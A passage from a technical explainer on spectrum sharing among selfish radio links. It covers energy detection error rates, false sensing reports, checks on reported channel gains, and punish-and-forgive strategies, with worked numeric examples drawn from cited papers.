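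The detector takes N samples of the received signal, averages their squared magnitudes and compares the result with a threshold γ:

(1/N) × (|y_1|² + … + |y_N|²) ≥ γ means that somebody is transmitting.

Noise alone sometimes exceeds the threshold, which causes a false alarm. Wu writes the probability as

ξ(α) = Γ(α T_s W_s, αλ/2) / Γ(α T_s W_s),

where α is the share of the slot spent listening, T_s the length of the slot, W_s the bandwidth and λ the threshold on a different scale. The product α T_s W_s is the number of samples, N. The function Γ(a, x) is the area under the curve t^(a−1) e^(−t) to the right of x, and Γ(a) is the whole area from zero, so the ratio is the share that lies beyond x. Shams and colleagues give the same formula as Γ(N, Nγ/σ²)/Γ(N), where σ² is the noise power. The two versions agree if λ/2 = T_s W_s γ/σ².

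For example, if a slot lasts one millisecond and the bandwidth is one megahertz, T_s W_s is 1,000, and a threshold of 1.2 times the noise power makes λ equal to 2,400. If the owner listens for a tenth of the slot, it gets 100 samples, and the false alarm probability is Γ(100, 120)/Γ(100), or about 2.8 percent.

The detector can also miss an intruder. If the intruder's signal is noise-like and arrives with power S, the received power rises from σ² to σ² + S, and the detector misses the signal with probability 1 − Γ(N, Nγ/(σ² + S))/Γ(N). The table gives the probabilities of both errors when the intruder's signal arrives at half the noise power and lasts the whole listening time.

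| Share of the slot spent listening | Samples | False alarm | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These false alarm rates are high for a system that punishes after every alarm. At 2.8 percent per slot, honest links would trigger a punishment after about 36 slots on average, or less than a twentieth of a second. Listening for a fifth of the slot would extend this to about 270 slots. The owner could also raise the threshold to 1.5 times the noise power. With 100 samples, false alarms would then occur only about six times in a million, but the detector would miss this intruder about half the time. Listening longer reduces both errors but leaves less time for transmission, and Wu calculates what share of the slot gives the best balance.

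Strong intruders are much easier to catch. In the symmetric two-link example, the link that invades its neighbour's half of the band sends 37.5 units of power there. A quarter of that arrives, which is nearly 19 times the noise in that half. With ten samples and a threshold of four times the noise, the neighbour would have a false alarm in about four of every billion listening periods and miss the invasion in about one of every 20,000. Intruders that arrive at about the noise level or below are difficult to detect. They do less damage, but it can still matter. For a link whose signal is 100 times the noise, an intruder at half the noise power lowers the data rate by about 9 percent.

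### When the noise level is uncertain

All these error rates assume that the owner knows the noise power. Shams and colleagues point out that noise power changes with temperature, hardware imperfections and the surroundings, so a fixed threshold can soon be wrong. In the example with 100 samples, a 10 percent rise in the noise would increase the false alarm rate from 2.8 to about 18 percent. If the noise rose by 25 percent, the noise alone would exceed the threshold on average, and listening for longer would make false alarms more likely because the detector would measure the higher noise more accurately.

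This uncertainty limits how weak a signal an energy detector can find. Engineers call this limit the SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. Suppose the noise power is known only to be between 0.9 and 1.1. If a receiver measures a power of 1.1, the noise could be 1.1 with no intruder, or 0.9 with an intruder adding 0.2. Measuring for longer cannot distinguish these cases.

Other detectors avoid the problem but have drawbacks. A matched filter compares the received signal with a known waveform and is the most sensitive detector for that waveform, but an intruder may use a waveform the owner doesn't know. Another method detects the regular patterns found in most communication signals but not in noise. It works well when the noise is uncertain but needs many samples and much more computation.

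Shams and colleagues instead adapt the threshold. Their detector uses a radar technique called constant false alarm rate detection, which compares the power at each frequency with the power at neighbouring frequencies. If the noise rises everywhere, the threshold rises with it. They compared five versions in simulations, with signals from a digital radio standard for emergency services and several kinds of jamming. Versions that ranked the neighbouring samples or discarded the highest ones kept the false alarm rate steadiest. Plain averaging did worse because strong interference at a few frequencies distorts the average.

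An adaptive threshold would be less useful against a link that spreads its power evenly over the whole band, because the detector only detects frequencies that stand out from their neighbours. The threshold would rise with the intruder's signal just as it does with noise. A selfish link also spreads its power evenly in the full-spread outcome, so this kind of detector could miss the deviation that the links most need to catch.

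Shams and colleagues also designed a jammer that exploits the adaptive threshold. The jammer pushed the false alarm rate close to 100 percent in the versions based on averages. They intend it for administrators who want to keep untrusted devices off a band, but in a repeated game a saboteur could use false alarms to make honest links punish one another.

### False energy readings in shared sensing

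Recent research on energy detection mostly studies settings where the detector's reading is itself the private measurement. A licensed user owns a radio band, and other devices may use it when the owner is not transmitting. A single device may fail to detect the owner, for example because a building blocks the signal, so the devices send their readings to a fusion centre, which combines them and decides whether the band is free.

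*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes greedy users who keep reporting that the band is occupied so that others leave and they can use it alone. A malicious user or a faulty device can produce the same false reading.

A simple average gives little protection against false reports. Suppose ten devices share a band, the noise power is 1 and the fusion centre declares the band occupied if the average reading is above 1.2. When the band is free, one device that reports 4 raises the average to 1.3, so the fusion centre wrongly declares the band occupied. It might notice such an extreme value, but three devices could also push the average above 1.2 by reporting 1.7 each, which is much less conspicuous. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, studied devices that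 send only yes-or-no reports and found that the damage depends mainly on the share of false reporters and much less on changes in the radio channel.

Gul, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A hybrid ensembling and autoencoder scheme for improving sensing reliability*, simulated false energy readings of four kinds.

| What the device reports | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Always high energy | The others leave a free band unused |
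| Always low energy | The others interfere with the licensed user |
| The opposite of the truth | Both errors |
| High or low energy at random | Less predictable errors that are harder to trace |

The liars know in every round whether the licensed user is transmitting, and they can choose readings that look statistically normal.

The defence has two stages. First, trained classifiers choose how many samples each device should take, given the strength of the signal it receives and the error rates the system can accept. After the devices send their readings, a denoising autoencoder cleans them. This neural network learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data, so it can replace a suspicious set of readings with the set that honest devices would probably have sent. The fusion centre bases its decision on the cleaned readings.

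In the simulations, the scheme made on average 98 to 99 percent fewer errors than two simple ways of combining the readings, and 93 to 97 percent fewer than three more advanced methods. But a network trained on examples may do worse against a kind of lie that the examples didn't include. A greedy user could also lie only when it most wants the band.

In the multiple-pilots check, the checkers choose the transmitted powers themselves, so they know what total to expect. The fusion centre collects readings because it doesn't know whether the licensed user is transmitting, so it can judge each reading only against the others. The cleaning stage makes lying less useful, much as a base station does when it selects phones by its own estimates of their channels, but a device that lies and fails is no worse off than if it had told the truth.

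## Checking reports against positions, behaviour and other agents' measurements

A receiver that multiplies all its cross gains by the same factor passes the multiple-pilots check in every round, but its report may still conflict with other information the agents have. A consistency check needs no special message because it compares the report with information that is already available, such as device positions, link data rates or another agent's measurements.

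### Gains have to fit a map

Radio signals weaken with distance, so a reported gain implies a distance, and the distances have to fit real positions in two or three dimensions. Etkin and colleagues test this fit with a check they call triangulation. They use metric multidimensional scaling to find the positions whose distances best match the implied ones, then look for gains that don't fit those positions.

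Suppose gain falls with the square of distance. The other links' measurements have placed three transmitters on flat ground, at the corners of a right-angled triangle with sides of 60, 80 and 100 metres. A receiver stands halfway along the longest side, 50 metres from each transmitter. If it multiplies all its gains by four, it halves the distances they imply.

| Gains the receiver reports | Implied distance to each transmitter | Does a position fit? |
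|---|---|---|
| True values | 50 m | Yes |
| Four times the true values | 25 m | No, because two of the transmitters are 100 m apart |
| A quarter of the true values | 100 m | Not on the ground, but 87 m above it |

Three transmitters on the ground can't expose the underclaim if the receiver might be in a tall building. A fourth transmitter on an upper floor would usually expose it. Triangulation also detects transmitters that send their pilots at the wrong power. If a transmitter doubles its power, every receiver estimates that it is closer than it really is.

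The check needs enough links. Two links have four gains, including the direct ones, but their four devices have five independent coordinates on a plane, so almost any set of gains fits some map. Five links have 20 cross gains and only 17 independent coordinates, so some sets of gains fit no map and the check can reject them. At least some agents must also be honest, because if all of them multiply their gains by four, the gains still fit a map half the size.

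Etkin and colleagues give two conditions, either of which allows triangulation to detect a common factor. The first is that signal loss depends only on distance. The second allows obstacles and reflections to change the gains at random, as long as the changes are independent between different transmitter-receiver pairs. Under the second condition, the check improves as the number of devices grows, because the random changes average out. Suppose obstacles typically raise or lower a gain by a factor of four. If the positions are known, averaging over nine transmitters (on a logarithmic scale) reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.6, and averaging over 100 reduces it to about 1.15. A receiver that doubles all the gains it reports would therefore be hard to detect with nine transmitters but easy to detect with 100.

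Real obstacles often break the independence condition. A receiver in a basement gets weaker signals from every transmitter, because they all pass through the same floor. The gains it honestly reports look just like those from a receiver that divides every value by the same factor. Adding transmitters doesn't help, since the floor affects every measurement alike. The checkers must either accuse honest receivers in basements or accept underclaims from receivers that could be in one.

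### Measuring a link's data rate

Triangulation checks cross gains. For direct gains, Etkin and colleagues use rate detection, in which another link decodes some of the suspect's ordinary traffic, works out the data rate and tells the other links. This exposes a link that has overstated its direct gain, because it can't reach the rate the sharing rule assigns to it.

Rate detection also makes underclaiming unprofitable in the symmetric two-link example. There, link 1 understated its direct gain to get more of the band and reached a rate of 4.87, although its report implied only 2.69. If others can measure its rate, it has to slow down to 2.69 to avoid detection, which is less than the 3.83 it would have had by telling the truth.

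Etkin and colleagues state that a link never benefits from underclaiming its direct gain under any rule that maximises the links' rates while keeping them in fixed proportions. The links could reach the same rates with the true gain as with the lower one, and possibly higher rates too. An underclaim therefore can't lead the rule to a higher set of rates, and the link that lied has to keep to the rate it is assigned. Etkin and colleagues report the same result for two other common rules, maximising a weighted sum of the rates and maximising the sum of their logarithms, provided that the links interfere strongly with each other.

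To decode a suspect's traffic, a checker must receive the suspect's signal with a higher ratio of signal to interference plus noise than the suspect's own receiver does. It must also know the codebook (the set of signals that represent possible messages) and have enough computing power to decode the signals. These conditions are demanding, but a dense network is more likely to contain a checker that meets them, and if one checker fails, another can try.

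The neighbour in the two-link example, receiver 2, doesn't meet the signal condition because it gets link 1's signal at a quarter of the strength that receiver 1 does. When both links are honest and keep to their halves of the band, receiver 2 could decode link 1's traffic only up to a rate of 2.84, so it couldn't confirm the true rate of 3.83. But it could still detect the underclaim. In the wider band that link 1 obtained by lying, receiver 2 could decode rates up to 3.54 if its own transmitter stayed out of that part of the band, which is enough for the 2.69 implied by the report but not for the true rate of 4.87. If receiver 2 failed to decode the traffic, link 1 would have to be sending faster than its report implied or using an unfamiliar code.

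Etkin and colleagues conclude that in a large or dense network, test messages, multiple pilots and triangulation together can detect any false cross gain that a single deviating link reports. The conclusion doesn't extend to groups of links that coordinate their false reports.

### Paying agents to match a peer

If several agents measure the same quantity, their measurements can serve as checks on one another. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, study a buyer who needs an accurate estimate but never learns the true value. Agents choose how much effort to put into measuring and what to report. Each one reports its raw measurement and its best estimate of the quantity, and the buyer pays it

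γ − β × (its estimate − another agent's measurement)².

The other agent's measurement is the true value plus independent noise, so an agent's best prediction of it is its own honest estimate. Any other report lowers the agent's expected payment.

For example, suppose the quantity varies around zero with a variance of 4 and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. An agent that measures 5 should estimate 4, because part of an extreme reading is probably noise. Honest agents have an average squared gap of 1.8. An agent that shifts its estimate by 1 in either direction adds 1 to its average squared gap, so it loses β on average.

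Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting, with the effort the buyer asks for, is a Nash equilibrium if the cost of effort meets a mild condition, which holds whenever each further gain in accuracy costs at least as much as the last. The buyer chooses β so that the requested effort is the agent's best choice, and γ so that the expected payment just covers the cost. The incentive is weaker for the raw measurement, which affects only someone else's payment, so the agent has no reason either to falsify it or to report it truthfully.

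This makes collusion easy, although Chen and colleagues don't model collusion. Suppose that in the example above a measurement costs the agent 1 unit of money, and that the cost rises in proportion to accuracy, measured as one divided by the noise variance. The formulas then give a β of about 1.56 and a γ of about 3.81. An honest agent receives 1 on average, which leaves no profit. If two agents whose reports the buyer compares with each other agree to skip the measurement and both report zero, there is no gap between their reports and each receives 3.81. Honest agents also risk losing money, because in about a quarter of cases the gap is large enough to make the payment negative.

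Chen and colleagues show that if the buyer compares every agent's report with the measurement of one agent known to be honest, each agent does best by making an honest effort and reporting its estimate honestly, whatever the others do. Two colluders then gain nothing from matching each other's reports.

### When agents care about the result

Some agents lie to influence the estimate. *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni, 2015) mentions the traffic app Waze, where people can send false reports to divert cars from their own streets. In the paper's model, each agent wants the final estimate to differ from the truth by some private amount.

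A single agent can shift a plain average by misreporting. Suppose ten phones report how long a street takes to drive, and the true answer is 5 minutes. If the other nine are honest, a resident who wants the app to show 7 minutes can report 25. A trimmed average, which discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports, would drop the false value and return 5. Farokhi and colleagues prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium under trimmed averages and the median, as long as every agent can measure the quantity exactly. However, all ten phones reporting 25 is also an equilibrium, because no phone could change the result alone.

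Truthful reporting can remain an equilibrium even when agents form coalitions. A trimmed average that discards the ten highest and ten lowest reports can withstand coalitions of up to ten agents, provided that no coalition includes half of all agents. The median withstands any coalition of fewer than half the agents.

Measurement noise is more damaging because it makes honest reports differ from one another, so an agent near the middle can move the median slightly without becoming an outlier. Farokhi and colleagues show that truth-telling is then no longer an equilibrium, and that when the median is used, each agent does best by adding its private bias to its measurement. The estimate still approaches the truth as the number of agents grows, but only because the model assumes that the biases are independent and centred on zero. If most residents want their street to look congested, the median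 will be too high however many of them report.

If agents did behave this way, an ordinary average of their reports would be more accurate than the median. Farokhi and colleagues suggest that a planner could announce the median and secretly use the average. The planner would then be lying to the agents, and the scheme would work only as long as they didn't find out.

### Forged channel reports

Peer comparison is of little use for radio channels because two receivers rarely measure the same channel. *Vulnerability and Protection of Channel State Information in Multiuser MIMO Networks* (Tung, Han and colleagues) cites evidence that channels quickly become unrelated once two clients are more than half a wavelength apart. Half a wavelength is about 6 centimetres at 2.4 gigahertz, a frequency used by much Wi-Fi equipment.

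Their 2014 paper examines access points that use several antennas to serve several clients at once. The access point combines the antennas' signals so that each client's message cancels out at the other clients. To do this, it needs each client to report its channel from every antenna. A client that sends a false report can disturb the cancellation and overhear another client's message. A client can also report its true channel multiplied by a constant, which changes how the access point divides its power.

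Tung and colleagues tested both attacks on radio test boards in an indoor space full of obstacles. The eavesdropper decoded the other client's data with fewer than 2 percent of the bits wrong on average. In the power experiments, when the access point gave each client's message equal received strength, a client that underclaimed gained 20 percent in capacity on average, and the other client lost 40 percent. When the access point maximised total throughput instead, a client had to overclaim to benefit, and it gained 13 percent on average. Most of that gain came from a few cases, and four-fifths of the transmissions gained less than 6 percent.

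In Tung and colleagues' defence, the access point sends a secret signal instead of the known one that clients normally use to measure their channels. Clients then send back distorted measurements that only the access point can correct, so a forger can't tailor its report to anybody's true channel. The clients need no changes, and signal quality falls by about one decibel. But a client can still multiply the distorted measurement by a constant. Tung and colleagues argue that nobody can detect this from the client's feedback alone, just as a driver can't tell from the speedometer alone that every reading is too high by the same factor. The driver needs other evidence, such as how long a familiar journey takes.

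They therefore try to make lying unprofitable. One power-allocation rule rewards underclaims and the other rewards overclaims, so the access point switches between them at random. In their tests, with a mix of 80 percent throughput-maximising and 20 percent equal-strength allocation, forgers either gained nothing or lost out, whatever constant they chose.

### Changing the channel in secret

In *SecCSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the access point alters the radio environment and checks whether clients' reports change accordingly. It does this with a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of small elements that reflect radio waves in adjustable ways. Each client's channel is the direct path plus a reflected path that depends on the panel's setting, which the client doesn't know.

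The access point collects reports in four rounds, using one setting and its reverse, then another and its reverse. Within each pair, it subtracts the second report from the first, which cancels the direct path, and divides the result by the setting. Both pairs should give the same answer. In the simplified example below, the direct path is 3, the reflected path is 2 and the settings are 1, −1, ½ and −½.

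| Four reports | First pair | Second pair | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 4, 2 (honest) | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 7, 1, 4, 2 (first report forged) | 6 | 4 | No |
| 10, 2, 8, 4 (all doubled) | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 8, 4, 7, 5 (3 added to each) | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Liu and colleagues add a second comparison to catch clients that forge their reports in the same way in every round. They conclude that false reports can then go undetected only if all clients multiply their reports by the same factor, and that a single honest report would expose this. The access point could generate that report itself.

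This conclusion seems too strong, because the access point doesn't know any client's true direct or reflected path. A client that doubles all four reports sends the same numbers as an honest client whose channel is twice as strong, and the factor cancels out of the second comparison as well. Honest reports from other clients don't change this. Adding the same amount to each report also goes undetected, because an honest client with a different direct path would send those numbers. The speedometer problem therefore remains, and the method can catch only forgeries that vary between rounds in a way the panel doesn't explain.

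Most of the evidence comes from such forgeries. In 14 of the 15 patterns that Liu and colleagues simulated, the forgery changed between rounds. With four antennas at each end and poor channel estimates, they detected over 95 percent of forgeries with the alarm threshold at 1.3 or lower, but false alarms fell below 25 percent only at thresholds above 1.4. With perfect channel estimates there were no false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest using a low threshold to detect forgery and a higher one to identify the forger. To identify the forger, they repeatedly split the group of clients in half and test each half alongside reports known to be reliable.

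They also ran a laboratory test in an echo-free chamber, with a rotating steel plate in place of the panel, and applied the forgeries to the measured channels afterwards. They report that the test exposed forgeries that multiplied every report by the same factor too. That is hard to explain, because there was only one client with one antenna, and by their analysis a lone client that does this should pass.

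### Verifiable information in a shared band

What agents have to report also matters when whole networks share a band. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) opened to commercial networks 150 megahertz of American spectrum used by naval radar and others. Existing users have priority, followed by companies that buy licences. Anyone else can use what is left for free after registering with one of several approved databases.

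Baig, Kash and colleagues (2018), in *Interference management for unlicensed users in shared CBRS spectrum*, prove that spectrum can be divided fairly among the free users' operators only if all of them share fully verifiable information about the locations of their base stations and the activity of their users. Without it, the division can be arbitrarily unfair. Locations help to show which stations interfere with one another, and activity shows how much spectrum each station needs.

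Base stations already have to report their location and antenna height. Baig and colleagues would also have each station report every minute its number of active users, the neighbouring stations it can hear and their signal strengths. The lists of neighbours would allow rough triangulation, because a station that claims to be far away shouldn't appear as a strong signal on several other stations' lists. In tests and simulations, their system raised throughput over the existing rules by 80 to 100 percent for more than 90 percent of data flows.

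User activity is harder to verify. In *Saving Private Cellular*, Tariq and Mittal (2026) object that an operator could inflate its user count with dummy SIM cards. In their example, two neighbouring stations have five and ten users, so dividing the band by user count gives the first station a third of it. Adding 15 active dummy cards would raise that station's share to two-thirds.

Tariq and Mittal prefer to start by giving each base station an equal share. An operator can't invent stations so cheaply, because each one needs equipment, installation and registration. Tariq and Mittal would then let neighbouring stations reuse each other's channels wherever this leaves no user worse off than under the equal split. For this, the operators would again have to report which users suffer interference.

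## Adding a verification stage to a repeated game

Detecting a lie deters lying only if the liar ends up worse off, and two links that share an unlicensed band have no authority that could fine them. Each link stays in its own half of the band because, if either cheats, both will spread their power over the whole band. Etkin and colleagues apply the same threat to the checks, so a false report has the same consequence as transmitting in the other link's half.

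Their modified game begins with a verification stage and continues with an endless series of sharing rounds.

1. The links measure the gains with pilots, which takes M time slots for M links.
2. They exchange the results and run the checks.
3. If a check exposes a deviation, all the links spread their power over the whole band forever.
4. Otherwise, each link calculates the division from the pooled reports and keeps to the power and data rate that the division gives it. If a link later departs from either, all the links spread their power forever.

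The verification stage is there to justify the original game's assumption that every link knows all the gains.

### Why honesty is the best reply

Etkin and colleagues argue that complying at every step is a Nash equilibrium. They therefore consider one link at a time and suppose that all the others comply. The argument needs five premises:

- Every link gets a lower rate from full-spread than from the division based on the true gains.
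- The other links detect any false cross gain and any pilot sent at the wrong power.
- They also detect an overclaimed direct gain.
- A link that underclaims its direct gain, and then keeps to the resulting rate, gets no more than an honest link.
- The links notice any later departure from the division, and they are patient enough for the threat of full-spread to outweigh a round of cheating.

A link that lies about a cross gain, sends a false pilot or overclaims its direct gain then gets its full-spread rate, which is lower than the rate it would have got by being honest. A link that underclaims its direct gain isn't punished but gains nothing. A link that cheats in the later rounds loses more than it gains, so it can't do better than comply.

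The game also has an equilibrium in which every link spreads its power from the start, whatever anyone reports. If all the others do this, a single link does best by spreading too, and reporting honestly makes no difference. Etkin and colleagues rely on a published standard or a regulator's rule to steer the links towards the cooperative equilibrium.

### Which check catches which lie

| Lie | Check that catches it |
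|---|---|
| Pilot too strong or too weak | Triangulation |
| One cross gain too high | Test messages, and multiple pilots if there are other cross gains to compare |
| All cross gains too high by the same factor | Test messages or triangulation |
| One cross gain too low | Multiple pilots, if there are other cross gains to compare |
| All cross gains too low by the same factor | Triangulation |
| Direct gain too high | Rate detection |
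| Direct gain too low | None, but rate detection holds the link to the rate it claimed |

The links can run most of these checks before any data flows. A liar caught then has gained nothing yet, so the punishment works however little the liar cares about the future. Rate detection works only once the links are transmitting, so a link that overclaims its direct gain may profit for a while. Whether the punishment deters that link depends on how much it cares about the future.

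### A link that understates its own direct gain

The others can't prove that a link has understated its direct gain, but rate detection forces the link to transmit no faster than its report implies. How much the link loses as a result depends on the sharing rule.

Suppose two links each have power 10, a direct gain of 1 and a cross gain of 2, with noise and bandwidth both equal to 1. They divide the band by proportional fairness, which maximises the product of their rates, R1 × R2. If both report honestly, each gets half the band and a rate of ½ log2(1 + 20), about 2.20 bits per second per hertz.

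Now link 1 reports a direct gain of 0.5. If it gets a share w of the band, the rule calculates the rates as

R1 = w log2(1 + 5/w) and R2 = (1 − w) log2(1 + 10/(1 − w)).

Their product is largest when w is about 0.478. Link 1 therefore gets slightly less of the band than before, and it has to transmit at about 1.68 to match its report. Even if nobody measured its rate, it could reach only 2.13 in this smaller share. The rule gives link 1 less bandwidth because a link with a weak signal is limited mainly by power and so makes poorer use of bandwidth.

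Other fairness rules respond differently to the same lie.

| Link 1's report and the rule | Share of the band | Rate it must keep to | Rate it could reach if nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, any of these rules | 50% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.5, proportional fairness | 47.8% | 1.68 | 2.13 |
| 0.5, largest total rate | 33.3% | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| 0.5, equal rates | 59.0% | 1.91 | 2.46 |

Rate detection is decisive only under the equal-rates rule, where the lie would otherwise raise link 1's rate to 2.46. Under the other two rules, the tempting lie is to overstate the gain. If link 1 reports a direct gain of 2 under the largest-total rule, it gets two-thirds of the band and can reach a rate of 2.67 there. But its report implies a rate of 3.30, so a neighbour that measures the rate will notice the shortfall.

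Etkin and colleagues' result that underclaiming never pays holds at any level of interference for the equal-rates rule. For the other two rules, every pair of links has to interfere strongly, which means that

c_ij c_ji > c_ii c_jj.

The product of the two cross gains has to exceed the product of the two direct gains. These products are 4 and 1 in the example. In the earlier symmetric example, with cross gains of 1/4, they are 1/16 and 1, so the result covers the equal-rates rule there but not the other two rules.

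The paper omits the proofs "for brevity", so readers have to trust it on the general result for many links. The two-link case is easy to confirm. Under strong interference, efficient sharing always gives the links separate pieces of the band. Reporting a lower gain then hurts a link in two ways, because it shrinks the link's piece and lowers the rate that the rule calculates for any given piece.

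### When there are few links

The table of lies and checks assumes a large or dense network and a single liar. Several liars working together can defeat some of the checks. With only two links, multiple pilots and triangulation are useless. Test messages still detect an overclaimed cross gain, but nothing detects an underclaimed one.

Strong interference makes this gap less serious. Once the links use separate parts of the band, the cross gains no longer affect the links' achievable rates. The cross gains are then needed only to decide whether interference is strong and to calculate how much full-spread would lower those rates.

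Strong interference also helps with rate detection, which requires a listener that receives the suspect's signal more strongly than the suspect's own receiver does. If the product of the cross gains exceeds the product of the direct gains, at least one transmitter reaches the neighbour's receiver more strongly than its own, but the other may not. In an example from Etkin and colleagues, transmitter 2 reaches receiver 1 with a gain of 10, transmitter 1 reaches receiver 2 with a gain of 0.5, and both direct gains are 1. In that case, only link 1 can reliably check the other link's rate.

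### When the checks make mistakes

The checks don't have to catch every lie. Suppose the links check once, before sharing begins, and catch a certain lie with probability p. Write C for the honest rate, P for the full-spread rate and L for the rate the liar gets if it passes. Lying does not pay if

pP + (1 − p)L ≤ C, or equivalently p ≥ (L − C)/(L − P).

In the symmetric example, where the honest rate is 3.83 and the full-spread rate is 2.28, a lie that would yield a rate of 4.87 is not worthwhile if the checks detect it at least 40 percent of the time.

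*Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* applies similar reasoning to transmitters that are supposed to fall silent while a radio telescope observes. According to *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (2026), a transmitter complies if

G + C < p(F + P),

where G is its gain from transmitting, C here is the cost of staying silent, F is a fine and P is the value of the future access it would lose. The probability p covers both detecting a violation and attributing it to the right transmitter. Raising p is often more effective than raising the penalty, and one way to do it is to embed an identifying mark in every transmitter's signal.

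Full-spread punishes everyone, so a false alarm harms every link. Ten links have 90 cross gains among them. If an honest receiver fails each test message with a probability of only 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of the 90 tests fails is about 9 percent, and in that case the links never cooperate. Etkin and colleagues acknowledge that permanent punishment may be too strict when measurements contain errors.

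### When the channels change

A single verification stage is enough only if the gains stay the same afterwards. Suppose somebody moves a metal cabinet in the proportional-fairness example, and link 1's direct gain falls from 1 to 0.8. Link 1's best rate in its half of the band then drops from 2.20 to 2.04. A neighbour that measures this rate cannot tell link 1 from a link that overclaimed its gain, although link 1's report was true at the time.

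The links could repeat the verification stage, but would have to do so very often if the devices are moving. At 2.4 gigahertz, a receiver moving at one metre per second covers half a wavelength in about 0.06 seconds, far enough that its channel is largely unrelated to the one it reported.

### When the punishment is too weak

Full-spread deters a link only if it leaves that link worse off. Etkin and colleagues compare three pairs of links, all with direct gains of 1. Case b is the earlier example of a strong link facing a weak one. The table also includes the proportional-fairness rates derived from their figures.

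| | Case a | Case b | Case c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of links 1 and 2 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Cross gain from transmitter 1 to receiver 2 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Cross gain from transmitter 2 to receiver 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Proportionally fair rates | 2.20 and 2.20 | 2.51 and 0.72 | 2.51 and 0.72 |
| Full-spread rates | 1.42 and 0.14 | 2.53 and 0.12 | 0.93 and 0.22 |
| Does full-spread hurt both links? | Yes | No, link 1 gains | Yes |

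Cases b and c have the same powers and fair rates, but the weak transmitter can do real damage to the strong link only in case c, where it is very close to the strong link's receiver. The strong link therefore has good reason to cooperate in that case.

In case b, the best option is to give link 1 at least its full-spread rate and then divide the band as fairly as possible. This lowers link 2's rate only slightly, from about 0.72 to 0.71. An equal-rates rule would not work, because link 2 can't exceed a rate of 1 even with the whole band to itself, and link 1 would never accept a rate that low.

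This solution also weakens the incentive to report honestly. Link 1 now gets 2.53 whether it cooperates or not, so it loses nothing if the others catch it lying. It can gain by understating the interference it receives. If it reports a cross gain of 0.95 when the true value is 1.1, its full-spread rate appears to be 2.62, and the others have to offer it that much to keep it cooperating. With only two links, no check would detect this lie. Triangulation might detect it in a larger network, but the lie would still be worth trying.

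Etkin and colleagues examined more generally how much rate is lost to selfishness by taking two links of equal power and varying both cross gains between 0 and 1. When the power was a tenth of the noise, full-spread was often too weak to enforce the proportionally fair division, but the disadvantaged link lost at most about 5 percent of its rate. When the power was ten times the noise, full-spread was too weak in fewer cases, but the loss could reach 50 percent when the links were very unequal.

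Etkin and colleagues show that cleverer jamming wouldn't help, because full-spread remains the harshest punishment even if the links can use any type of signal. Hoang and colleagues describe a proposal to add an intervention device, which monitors the links and interferes with deviants. In simulations, the device widened the range of outcomes that the links could sustain and roughly halved the discount factor they needed. But somebody has to install and control it, and the links share an unlicensed band because nobody is in charge of that band.

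### Punish-and-forgive

Wu objects that permanent punishment is harsher than necessary and hurts honest links as much as the deviant. Since the purpose is to prevent deviations, the punishment only has to last long enough to cancel what the deviant gains.

Under Wu's punish-and-forgive rule, if a link deviates in one slot, the links play non-cooperatively for the next T − 1 slots and then resume cooperation. A link's average payoff per slot is r_C under cooperation and r_S when all links play selfishly, and R_D is the most it can get in the slot where it deviates.

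To find T, compare the two choices from that slot onwards. A deviant gets at most R_D, then r_S in each of the T − 1 punishment slots, and then r_C again. A link that complies might get nothing in the first slot, because it may be another link's turn, but it gets r_C in every slot after that. The payoffs before the deviation and after the punishment are the same, so they cancel. Deviating does not pay if

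R_D < (r_C − r_S)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1)).

When δ is close to 1, the sum in the second bracket is close to T − 1, which gives

T > R_D/(r_C − r_S) + 1.

All the links use the same T, so T has to be long enough for the link with the highest R_D/(r_C − r_S).

In the symmetric example with power 100, r_C is 3.83, r_S is 2.28 and a link that invades its neighbour's half gets 4.14. T must then exceed 4.14/1.55 + 1, or about 3.7, so T = 4 is enough and the punishment lasts three slots. Less patient links need a longer punishment. With δ = 0.9, T rises to 5, and with δ below about 0.73 no punishment is long enough to meet the condition. The condition is stricter than it needs to be here, because it assumes a compliant link gets zero in the first slot, when it gets 3.83. Invading therefore gains a link only 0.31, which a single slot of punishment would cancel.

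Unequal links need much longer punishments. If a link gets only 0.02 more from cooperation than from selfish play and can get 3 by deviating, the punishment length T has to exceed 151. As the benefit of cooperation approaches zero, the required length grows without limit. In case b, even permanent punishment is too weak, so forgiveness doesn't help.

The formula also assumes that the links detect a deviation within one slot, but a false report can keep benefiting the link that made it until the others notice. In the equal-rates example where link 1 understated its gain and reached 4.87 instead of 3.83, ten undetected rounds would give it an extra 10.4 in total, and full-spread would have to last at least seven rounds to cancel that. The links would also have to measure the gains again before resuming cooperation, or they would go back to using the same false report.

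### What a false alarm costs

Wu also calculates what cooperation is worth when detectors make mistakes. As before, α is the share of each slot spent listening and ξ the probability of a false alarm. A slot of cooperation then brings (1 − α)r_C. With probability 1 − ξ, cooperation continues in the next slot. Otherwise the links first go through T − 1 slots of punishment. Solving for the average payoff u gives

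u = [(1 − δ)(1 − α)r_C + (δ − δ^T)ξ r_S] / [1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)ξ].

Suppose the links in the symmetric example listen for a tenth of each slot, have a false alarm in 2.8 percent of slots and use a discount factor of 0.99. Without false alarms, each link would average 3.45.

| Punishment | Average payoff with false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5 slots (T = 6) | 3.31 |
| 149 slots (T = 150) | 2.65 |
| Permanent | 2.59 |

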